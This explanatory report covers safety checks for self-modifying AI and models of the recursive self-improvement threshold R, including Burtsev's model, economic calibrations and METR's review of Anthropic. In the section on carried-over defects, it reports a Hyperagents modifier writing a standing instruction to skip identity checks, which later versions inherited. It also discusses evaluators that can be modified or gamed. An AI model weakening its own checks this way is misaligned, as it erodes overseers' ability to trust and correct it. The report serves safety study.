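# Verifying the safety of self-modifying AI near a threshold of self-amplifying improvement

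## What a self-modifying system is and what checking one means

A self-modifying AI system changes what determines its own behaviour. It may rewrite its prompts (the standing instructions a language model receives with each task), its tools, the program code around the model, or its weights (the numbers the model learned in training). It may also change its training process or help design the system that will replace it. When better versions help make still better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some AI companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to better models, while others apply it only to AI that does the whole job by itself.

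A developer can check an ordinary program before release and keep relying on the result, because the program doesn't change. With a self-modifying system, a person or procedure has to decide whether to accept each new version before it goes into use.

The idea of self-amplifying improvement predates any machine capable of it. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared a mind that receives an idea to an atomic pile that receives a neutron. Below a critical size the disturbance dies away, and above it the disturbance grows. John von Neumann, who was then working on machines that build other machines, held that a machine below a certain complexity can build only something simpler than itself, while a machine above it can build others at least as complex, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). The best-known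 version of the argument is by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 2001 and 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a "seed AI", whose self-improvement raises its capacity to improve as well as its performance on some task. Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about growth rates, specifically how much a system gains by reinvesting its intelligence in itself.

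### Proposer, evaluator and gate

Most current systems run a similar loop. A proposer, usually a language model, examines how the incumbent (the version now in use) performs and generates a candidate (the proposed new version). An evaluator measures the candidate. The evaluator may be a benchmark, a test suite, another model acting as judge, or a human reviewer. A gate then uses the evidence to accept the candidate or keep the incumbent. A safety gate is a gate that checks whether the candidate is safe.

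Huang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HookEvo*, built a loop in which the parts are easy to tell apart. A small language model with frozen weights does household, database, shopping and command-line tasks in simulation. A separate model reads the records of its runs and proposes one change to the software around it. A controller then runs candidate and incumbent on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and averages the difference in score:

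Δ = (1/n) Σ [rᵢ(candidate) − rᵢ(incumbent)]

where rᵢ is the score on run i and n the number of runs. The pairing keeps a candidate from looking good merely because it drew easier tasks. The controller accepts the candidate if it improves the training score, if the new code had some visible effect on at least one run, and if the score on a separate validation set, where there is one, does not fall. Otherwise the incumbent stays. On 109 household tasks kept out of the search, the best version completed 95.41%, against 16.51% for the bare model.

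That acceptance rule has no safety criterion, so a candidate that finished more tasks by riskier means would pass. Three of the four benchmarks also had no validation set, so the controller judged candidates on the same training tasks the proposer had drawn its ideas from. *Compile Once, Run Cheap (2026)*, on skills for robots, has a stricter test: a skill must succeed on at least 95% of unseen layouts, and a single safety abort disqualifies it regardless of its success rate. The instructions also forbid the skill's author to modify the evaluator, though a rule in a prompt is by itself weaker protection than denying the author write permission to the evaluator's file.

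A safety gate's false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts an unsafe candidate, and its true acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a safe one. Both matter, because a gate that rejected every candidate would never let an unsafe one through but would also end all improvement.

### What the system changes

Changes to prompts and tools are the easiest to inspect because a reviewer can read them. The work of Huang and colleagues is an example. One accepted change added a log of successful database writes and used it to stop the model from repeating a write or submitting too early.

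An agent is a model placed in a loop with tools, so that it acts, observes the result and acts again. Changing an agent's code can also change how it modifies itself. In *Hyperagents (2026)*, the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes modifications form a single editable program, so the system can rewrite the procedure it uses to generate its later versions.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights between periods of work in a simulated household. In the session that produced its one lasting edit, the agent found that 1,366 of 4,418 steps had ended without any action because its replies ran into the length limit. It traced the problem to a direction in its internal activations and adjusted one block of weights along that direction. After 13 paired tests against the unedited agent, the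 edit passed its only confirmation test, on 256 reserved tasks. The edited agent completed 45.2% of fresh tasks, compared with 41.6% for the unedited one. In another session, the agent's own small tests showed a gain that the reserved tasks did not confirm, and the edit was not kept. One accepted edit in four sessions is weak support for the paper's claims of continual, recursive self-improvement, but the reserved tasks did screen edits as intended.

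A system can also change the process that builds its successor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. Anthropic says its AI, Claude, leads 26% of its model research under human supervision. In such cases, the self-modifying system is the laboratory, including its people and models, and part of the gate is the decisions people make in meetings.

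The place of a change does not settle how far its effects go. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, use the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It might add an instruction to its prompt to run the tests first, which changes how it works. It might alter the rule that selects examples for its own training, which changes how it learns. Or it might replace the procedure that revises such rules, which changes how it will improve from then on. In symbols, with h for the agent's working policy, B for the choices that govern its learning, and U for the procedure that revises those choices:

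hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here A is the learning process, E is new experience and F is feedback on earlier attempts. U, the revision procedure, appears on both sides of the second equation because it can revise itself. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that do this. The loop of Huang and colleagues does not qualify because its proposer and acceptance rule never change. The household agent is a borderline case because its nightly procedure is fixed, but the model it edits also proposes the next edit.

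### Tests, statistical certificates and proofs

Suppose a tester wants to check that an agent never deletes a file outside its own working folder. The tester runs the agent on 300 tasks and sees no forbidden deletion. Testing like this takes few resources and often finds faults that nobody had thought to look for, but it doesn't measure how likely a failure is in runs that nobody tried.

Statistical certification uses an assumption about the test tasks to bound the failure rate. If the 300 tasks are independent draws from the tasks the agent will meet in use, and p is the true probability of a forbidden deletion per task, then the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. After 300 clean runs, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. That could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million tasks, and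 a bound of one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The bound is also invalid if the tasks in use differ from the test tasks, or if somebody picked this candidate out of many because it did well on those same 300.

A formal proof covers every input at once by deriving, from the code and stated assumptions about the machine, that no input leads to a forbidden deletion. Its guarantee depends on the specification, the precise statement of the property. If the specification forbids deleting files but not overwriting them, the file can still be lost even though the proof is correct. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite itself only after proving the rewrite beneficial. Zhang and colleagues observe that working systems use statistical approximations instead.

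Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) draw the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They call an evaluator a verifier if it has a soundness guarantee, meaning that anything it passes has the property being checked, and a judge if it is a learned or prompted model without that guarantee. In their survey of 1,250 papers, they rank evaluators from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and they find that self-improvement has worked best where the evaluator ranks high, as in code and mathematics. Part of that pattern may arise because success is also easiest to demonstrate in those fields.

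### Why a certificate for version n does not cover version n + 1

A certificate covers only version n of a system, with its particular weights, code and prompts, and under particular assumptions about its tasks. Applying its conclusion to version n + 1 requires a further premise. This could be a new check of that version, a proven limit on how much the change can alter behaviour, or the fact that the certified property depends only on parts the change left alone. For example, if an operating system that the agent cannot alter blocks deletions outside a given folder, that guarantee still holds after the agent's prompt changes.

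Even a small change needs a new check, because its size doesn't indicate how far its effects will reach. The edit that Fan and colleagues report changed one block of weights in one layer, yet it reduced the share of wasted steps across the held-out tasks from 45.9% to 39.5%. Pu and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. A statistical certificate has a further weakness, because a version that acts differently encounters different situations, which the old sample of tasks may no longer resemble.

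Defects carry over to later versions more easily than safety certificates do. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the *Hyperagents* system, in which some benchmark tasks used self-signed certificates, with which a website's operator vouches for the site's identity. The part of the program that writes modifications responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the identity check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. If an update rewrites the tests, an unchanged score no longer means the same thing.

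### Three meanings of "threshold"

Self-improvement reaches its critical threshold when recursive feedback is strong enough to balance the rate at which further progress gets harder. The strength of this feedback is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of further AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides that strength by the rate at which progress gets harder to define a recursive reproduction number, R, so the threshold is at R = 1. As a rough picture, if each improvement leads to 0.8 of a further improvement of the same size, the total levels off at five times the first improvement, but if each leads to 1.2, the total keeps growing. Burtsev stresses that the crossing need not happen at any particular level of capability, and that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of it.

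People also use "threshold" to mean a level of capability. One example is the automated AI researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028. Another is the "introspection threshold" of Zhang and colleagues, which a system would cross once it could form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. They argue that current language models have not crossed it.

Finally, companies and governments set thresholds in their policies. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined work on a model called Astra to research environments with higher security because of preliminary evidence that it might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's own framework. That threshold concerned hacking skill and had no direct connection with R. A threshold for AI research can also be set in the wrong place. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates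 AI systems, objects that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. A policy that waited for full automation might therefore take effect after R had already passed 1.

### Two claims to examine

One claim is that self-modification may scale quickly. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press, in an explainer carried by Fortune, that the work speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI operates much faster than people do. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in the same article that models have helped write their successors' code for years, and that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that gains in most autonomous loops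 level off early. Aguirre's point is about how long each step takes, but the dispute is mostly about how much each step adds.

The other claim is that self-modification may become harder to predict. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that nobody has a clear framework even for thinking about the likely outcomes. At a meeting in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which going ahead would make sense. The suggestions ranged from repairing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to participants having different futures in mind: a stronger version of today's AI, an AI that acts directly in the physical world, or one whose thinking people could no longer follow. This is good evidence that informed people disagree,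 but it doesn't measure predictability, so the claim is still a hypothesis. A testable form of it is that forecasts of the next version's behaviour get worse as R approaches 1.

The claims about speed and unpredictability are independent. Growth at a steady rate can be very fast and still easy to forecast, and slow growth can change abruptly. Speed would give a safety gate more candidates to check each month and less time for each, while unpredictability would produce candidates unlike any the evaluator has been shown to judge reliably.

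## When self-improvement starts to amplify itself

The reproduction number R comes from a small mathematical model that Burtsev published in August 2026. The derivation of R shows which features of a laboratory move the threshold and which only change the pace of improvement.

### Deriving the threshold

The system in Burtsev's model is a whole laboratory, including its AI models, staff, computers and procedures for testing and training successors. A single number, x, measures the laboratory's research capability. It is calculated from a fixed set of research tasks with a fixed standard of success. Each task's cost at the starting date is divided by its current cost, and x is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios. Halving the cost of every task raises x by about 0.69.

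Four quantities describe the feedback:

- a, the recursive gain, is the proportional rise in research productivity that one more unit of x would bring if the laboratory could use all of it.
- χ, the operational closure, is the fraction of that gain that survives the development pipeline. AI-written code that fails its tests, or an idea that never gets time on the computers, contributes nothing to the successor.
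- σ, the frontier hardness, is the proportional fall in research productivity per unit of x as the remaining problems get harder.
- τ is the delay before a gain in capability comes back as faster research.

χ depends on the process more than on how autonomous the AI is. A laboratory whose staff review everything can have a high χ if they review quickly and well, and a fully automated one can have a low χ if most of its results fail evaluation. Slower review lowers χ, which makes it a possible brake.

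The speed of progress is a product of three factors:

dx/dt = r · f(x(t)) · exp[Φ(x(t − τ))]

Here r is the baseline rate, which depends on staff, money and computing power. The factor f shrinks as problems get harder, and σ is the rate at which the logarithm of f falls as x rises. Φ is the accumulated help from AI, and it rises by χa for each unit of x. Φ depends on capability at the earlier time t − τ because the help takes time to arrive.

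Now suppose the laboratory makes a small extra improvement, ξ, while its capability is already growing at speed v. The harder frontier cuts the speed by the fraction σξ. The extra help from AI raises it by the fraction χaξ, with ξ taken at the earlier time. The extra improvement therefore changes according to

dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t − τ)

A trial solution ξ = e^(λt) grows if λ is positive and fades if λ is negative. Substituting it gives

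λ + vσ = vχa · e^(−λτ)

At the boundary between growth and decay λ is zero, and the equation reduces to σ = χa. The recursive reproduction number is the ratio of the two:

R = χa/σ

As a hypothetical example, suppose a = 0.3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. Then R is 0.75, and an extra improvement fades. If the laboratory reorganised its testing so that χ rose to 0.8, R would rise to 1.2 and the same improvement would grow, even though the AI itself was no better.

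In the minimal model, adding staff or computers raises r, and therefore v, but doesn't move the threshold, because v multiplies both the damping term and the feedback term. Without a delay, λ = vσ(R − 1), so doubling v doubles λ. Gains then fade twice as fast below the threshold and grow twice as fast above it. Outside the minimal model, more computing power could also shorten the queue for experiments, which would raise χ, or make AI more useful to researchers, which would raise a. Burtsev allows for both effects, and a real laboratory that doubled its computers would probably see some of each.

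The delay doesn't move the threshold either, because e^(−λτ) equals 1 when λ is zero. But it does limit how fast a supercritical laboratory can improve, since λ cannot exceed ln R/τ however much research the laboratory does. At R = 2, a gain can double at most once per development cycle. At R = 1.2, with a half-year cycle, a gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, and growth that slow could easily be mistaken for ordinary progress.

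### How amplification ends

Suppose the current way of building AI has a limit, X, that no amount of research within it can exceed. Burtsev models the approach to the limit with f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β, which gives

σ = β/(X − x)

As x approaches X, σ grows without bound. If a and χ stay finite, R falls towards zero, so every period of amplification ends before x reaches X. The laboratory keeps its gains. A new architecture or training method could then raise X, push R above 1 again and start another period of amplification.

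Burtsev ran this model with four values of a, holding everything else constant. Capability starts at 0 and its limit is 1, with β = 2 and a delay of half a year. χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the AI improves. Burtsev puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at x = 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance on the same tasks, at x = 0.8. The peak values of R below follow from the model's formula, R = aχ(1 − x)/2.

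| Scenario | a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the weakly supercritical scenario, R starts at 0.75, is above 1 only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, and is well below 1 by the time AGI arrives. ASI still comes 71 years sooner than without feedback. In the smooth scaling scenario, R never rises above 1, but feedback still brings ASI forward by 22 years. Much of a laboratory's progress can therefore come from AI feedback even when R is below 1.

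These dates are not forecasts. Burtsev chose a, β and the shape of χ to show different kinds of behaviour, because no existing data separate the three. The 24 years to AGI come from expert surveys with a median date of around 2050. Even the 72-year interval depends on where ASI is placed on the scale. Without feedback, the time to reach x is 24x/(1 − x) years, so moving ASI from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut the interval from 72 years to 32. Comparing rows is more informative than looking at any single row, though the comparison also depends on the assumption of a fixed limit.

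Burtsev also considers shortages of chips, power and buildings. In this scenario, ASI needs 100 times the computing capacity of AGI, and capacity grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. If the world has twice the capacity AGI needs when AGI arrives, the remaining fiftyfold growth takes (ln 50)/0.25, or about 15.6 years, nearly four years longer than the interval in the weakly supercritical scenario. The shortage delays deployment but doesn't change R at a given capability.

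### Several laboratories together

Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and sometimes use each other's models, so a gain in one can speed up research in another. Burtsev collects these effects in a matrix with entries

Kᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ/σᵢ

where gᵢⱼ is how much a unit gain at laboratory j raises research productivity at laboratory i, and σᵢ is the frontier hardness at i. The diagonal entries are the laboratories' own reproduction numbers. The group is supercritical if the matrix's spectral radius, here its largest eigenvalue, is above 1.

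For example, suppose three laboratories each have an R of 0.6 on their own, and a one-unit gain at any of them produces a further 0.25 units at each of the others. If all three improve by one unit, each then gains 0.6 units from its own improvement and 0.25 from each of the other two. The total is 1.1, so the gains grow from round to round. If the laboratories stopped learning from each other, the gains would fade.

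Burtsev compares three scenarios. In a world of closed laboratories, the leader starts exactly at R = 1 and shares little, and the interval from AGI to ASI is 6.1 years. In an open ecosystem, every laboratory is subcritical and research effort is 20% lower, yet strong sharing cuts the interval to 2.8 years. Global competition between blocs, with 20% more effort but slower exchange, reaches AGI soonest, after 9.0 years, and ASI 4.4 years later. The ranking depends on the numbers Burtsev chose, but whatever the numbers, a company could measure its own R correctly, find it well below 1, and still belong to a supercritical group.

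### The same threshold in economic terms

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stayed constant. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

Their basic model follows two quantities. One is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a laboratory needs half the computing power to train a model of a given ability. The other is AI capability, C. Three elasticities connect them:

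- s is how the rate of new algorithmic improvements responds to A, with C held constant.
- p is how that rate responds to C.
- q is how C responds to A.

Past discoveries affect the search for new ones directly, with strength s. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. Along this second loop the elasticities multiply: 1% more efficiency gives q% more capability, which gives pq% more improvement. Adding the two loops gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

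s + pq > 1

The threshold is 1 because efficiency can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if the flow of improvements grows in proportion to it. If 1% more efficiency brings more than 1% more improvements, the growth rate rises. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, s has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Rearranging the condition gives pq/(1 − s) > 1, which is Burtsev's ratio in different notation, apart from the delay. The product pq corresponds to χa, the feedback that gets through, and 1 − s corresponds to σ, the rate at which progress gets harder. Burtsev notes that the two derivations were independent. Their agreement makes an algebraic error unlikely, but both models reduce research ability to very few numbers, and an error in that step would affect both.

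Cunningham and colleagues examine in more detail than Burtsev how the loop can weaken. AI may speed up only some parts of training. If training has two necessary stages whose costs add up, and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost and the acceleration stalls. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double that efficiency. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls. They also show that the narrow capabilities that help to optimise algorithms could accelerate without the broad ones that matter to the economy.

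Better AI also earns more revenue, which buys more computers and data, which produce better AI. These financial loops can push a system over the threshold when the research loop alone would not. Cunningham and colleagues expect the financial loops to be slower, so they leave them out of their calibration.

### A rough calibration

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues split p in two. More capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces algorithmic improvements. The condition becomes a product of three terms:

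(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A 2024 estimate found that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Staff and experimental computing power also roughly tripled, so the ratio is ln 3/ln 3, or about 1. The last term comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). For improvement to amplify itself, the middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a one-point gain on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

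There is almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that using AI helped engineers. Anthropic engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives an R of about 0.56.

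The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and is the median answer of 130 research staff who were asked in March 2026 how much more output they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Research also needs experiments, and if labour counts for half of research effort, a true fourfold gain in labour comes to only about 4% per point. The estimate also pairs a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

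A second way to estimate the middle term, without staff surveys, is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by a number for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates based on a 2023 study put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. Reaching the threshold would require spending half of the research budget on running AI models at the higher value, and all of it at the lower value. No company has published its actual share.

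R could also be higher. The 9% is an average over a period that began when AI was of little use to researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current figure is higher. The return to research is also uncertain. They list another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. That would make the return ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and lower the required gain to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would give an R of roughly 1.2. But R could also be lower. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, the return is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. The threshold would also be higher if new algorithms pay off mainly in larger training runs, as work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests,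 because the condition assumes constant computing power.

Most of these corrections leave R below 1, but replacing one published estimate of algorithmic progress with another is enough by itself to raise R above 1.

### Where AI development stands

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at one company's self-improvement loop. METR staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

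METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and adding models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

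Readers have to take that last figure, the share due to AI, largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted what METR describes as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions are no reason to suspect that it was made to change them.

Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. Its public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

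#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A laboratory can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of 90%, to April 2024, and links it to models that reason at length before answering and to more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). So a change of training method can nearly double the pace without much help from AI systems doing research. METR's comparison period starts at about that time, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier one, but a similar change could still have contributed to it. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

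Public models give weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at them could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR was able to include, rule out that reading.

Growth in computing power is the main rival explanation for the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not account for it. But laboratories also use compute to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,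 so doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Allowing for such an increase in compute for experiments, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

This matters for R because Cunningham and colleagues' condition holds computing power constant. If a company pays for experiments because its AI has become more useful, those experiments belong to the loop that runs through money. A strong loop of that kind would be weak evidence about whether research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers.

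#### Whether a doubled pace means R is above 1

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to run perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress depends on both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, it rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9. Because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, Cotra estimates that the labour speedup has to be about 10, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

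R depends on how much AI's help increases with each further gain in capability, while even a tenfold speed-up of labour shows only how much AI helps now. A company that gave all its researchers a much better tool on a single day would suddenly speed up. If R were below 1, the boost would then wear off as problems got harder, unless the company kept hiring or buying computers.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore treats the two questions separately. The report made Davidson much more inclined to expect AI to take over AI research soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. In the first stage of the loop, a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in research labour, so that stage is much stronger than Davidson had believed. In the second, extra labour doubled the pace without running into a shortage of experiments.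 This is evidence against economists who expect such a shortage to limit progress immediately, though it could still do so later. For the third stage, from total research effort back to capability, the evidence only slightly favours a stronger effect. Davidson concludes that acceleration may or may not become self-sustaining.

The second step assumes that growth in computing power has not accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic scaled up its experiments along with its AI labour, then the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour can achieve without more experiments. Figures for Anthropic's experimental compute over the past two years would largely settle this.

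#### Where AI falls short by itself

Tests suggest that AI working alone still lacks some of the skills research requires. Cunningham and colleagues summarise mixed results from system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. Models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a study that gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the work. The agents handled the engineering but failed at choosing hypotheses and recognising when to start over. Salvaggio adds that the gains METR measured are mostly on tasks with answers a computer can check, which is what current training methods reward.

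These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people still choose the questions and AI does much of the rest, but they bear on whether the speed-up can continue. If AI remains weak at finding new directions, human judgment becomes the bottleneck, and the loop weakens in the way Cunningham and colleagues describe. But these results date from summer 2026 or earlier, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

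On this evidence, the loop at Anthropic is probably much stronger than it was a year ago. The evidence doesn't establish that R is above 1 there, and the calibration is too loose to rule it out. Nobody has published an estimate for the laboratories as a group. A direct test would randomly assign research teams a newer or older model and compare how much progress they made with the same computing power. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for such a trial and for figures on what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI models.

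## Why prediction gets harder near the threshold

Capability forecasts for a self-improving system predict how far and how fast it will improve. Behaviour forecasts predict what a particular edit will do, such as whether a model that has learned to write better code will still refuse to help with fraud. Either kind of forecast can be right when the other is wrong. A developer might know almost to the month when the next model will reach some benchmark score and still have little idea how it will treat a user who lies to it.

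Simple arithmetic shows why capability forecasts get worse as R approaches 1. The evidence about behaviour forecasts comes from experiments on individual edits and doesn't involve R.

### How far an improvement carries

As an illustration with invented numbers, take the simple picture in which each improvement leads to R more of the same size. Below the threshold, the total effect, including the original improvement, is

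1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If a laboratory measures its R as 0.5, with an error of up to 0.04 either way, the total lies between about 1.9 and 2.2. If it measures 0.95 with the same error, R could be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99, and the total anywhere from about 11 to 100. The error has a greater effect in the second case because it is much larger relative to 1 − R. Real measurements are much less precise. The inputs that Cunningham and colleagues collected are compatible with an R of 0.56, which gives a total of 2.3, and with an R of 1.2, which gives no finite total.

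The gap grows slowly. The original improvement and the nine rounds after it add up to 6.8 if R is 0.91 and to 9.6 if R is 0.99. With a development cycle of half a year, those nine rounds take four and a half years. So a laboratory near the threshold can forecast the next year or two fairly well and still be wrong by a factor of nine about the eventual total.

A second illustration adds chance. Suppose the number of further improvements that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events, with mean R. Epidemiologists use the same model for outbreaks. The total now varies from case to case, with

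mean = 1/(1 − R) and variance = R/(1 − R)³

At R = 0.9 the mean total is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. At R = 0.99 the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 995. Even someone who knew R exactly therefore couldn't predict with any precision how much a single improvement would lead to. Most improvements lead to almost nothing and a few lead to a great deal. The median total is 2 at both values of R, so somebody who watched typical improvements could hardly tell a laboratory with a mean of 10 from one with a mean of 100. Even above the threshold, at R = 1.2, a chain that starts from a single improvement dies out about 69% of the time.

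A laboratory makes many improvements, and the random variation among them partly averages out. For 1,000 independent improvements, the standard deviation of the combined total is about 31% of its mean at R = 0.99 and about 9% at R = 0.9. The averaging would be weaker in practice because research results build on one another and a few matter far more than the rest.

The third illustration is about dates. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that capability x becomes infinite within a finite time if it always grows at least as fast as kx^(1+ε), where k and ε are positive constants. If it follows that rule exactly,

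dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

and starts at x = 1, it blows up at time 1/(kε). Halving a small ε therefore doubles the date. With k = 0.5 per year, the date is 20 years away if ε is 0.1 and 40 years away if ε is 0.05. If ε is zero the growth is merely exponential and the date never comes. After two years, x has reached 2.87 in the first case, 2.79 in the second and 2.72 in the third. An observer would have to measure capability to within about 3% to tell them apart.

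Cunningham and colleagues write ε for the amount by which s + pq exceeds 1. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the exponent from a company's records, as the slope of the logarithm of growth against the logarithm of capability. But that slope depends on where zero is set on the capability scale, so adding a constant to every score would change the estimate even though nothing real had changed.

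No real quantity becomes infinite, so the blow-up date is best read as the time by which the growth rule must have stopped applying. Jafari and colleagues also derive ceilings on growth from power supply, memory and bandwidth. The illustration shows how sensitive such a date is, but gives no reason to expect one.

### Why the crossing is hard to see

Written in terms of R, Burtsev's equation for the growth rate λ of an extra improvement is

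λ + vσ = vσR · e^(−λτ)

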